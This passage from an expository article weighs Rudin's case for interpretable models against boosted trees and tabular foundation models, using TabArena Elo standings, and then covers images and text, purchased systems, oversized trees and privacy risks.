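A larger comparison is less favourable. TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, introduced, ranks models on 51 datasets with Elo scores, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected 10 wins for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings for autumn 2026:

| Model | Elo, all datasets | Elo, predicting a number | Possible reduction in error |
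|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 4.4% |

The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, with the best method for each dataset. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, which learns from many tables in advance, then uses a new table's labelled rows as examples.

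These scores imply that CatBoost would beat an EBM about 70% of the time and Kumo-Tabular would beat it about 98% of the time. But Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one. For a model with an AUC of 0.90, cutting the error by 20.6% would raise the AUC to about 0.92. That gain could be worth a lot to a large lender but might not justify using an unreadable model for bail decisions.

Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, at least for classification. It is weaker for predicting numbers, and the newest foundation models have widened the performance gap considerably. The gap still varies by dataset. In the study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the EBM scored 0.843 and the best alternative 0.844, though that comparison did not include the current leading models.

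The choice of readable model can matter even more. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358, where 1 is perfect, while a decision tree scored 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so developers have to try several. Models that search for a very compact form also took much longer to train. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly advises starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

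### When a readable model is not an option

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text. A single pixel means little, so even a short formula over pixels would be unreadable. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli would instead have the language model extract facts from a text and pass them to a readable probability model, which would do the reasoning. Turning language into the right facts is the difficult step, and Leonelli calls it unsolved.

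Many organisations also use models that somebody else built. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can't make it interpretable and may only be able to send it queries. Post-hoc explanation may then be the only way to examine it. This justifies explaining a model already in use, but not buying another opaque one, because the hospital could require an interpretable model in its next contract.

An interpretable model can also be too large to read. A decision tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves. A person can follow the 20 conditions behind one prediction but can't see what the tree does in general. An EBM with 50 features has 50 curves and up to 1,225 surfaces for pairs of features.

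Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of individual predictions can be useful for every input only if the model is simple. This partly supports Rudin, since a simple enough model may not need a separate explainer. But they also count a function as simple if its slopes are small and change gradually, and a neural network with an unreadable formula can meet that condition.

Using an interpretable model does not solve the privacy problem either. Publishing one reveals the whole model, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership inference succeeded more often against interpretable models than against black boxes. Differential privacy can also be applied to interpretable models. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite a version of explainable boosting machines (EBMs) that offers a formal privacy guarantee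 with promising accuracy.
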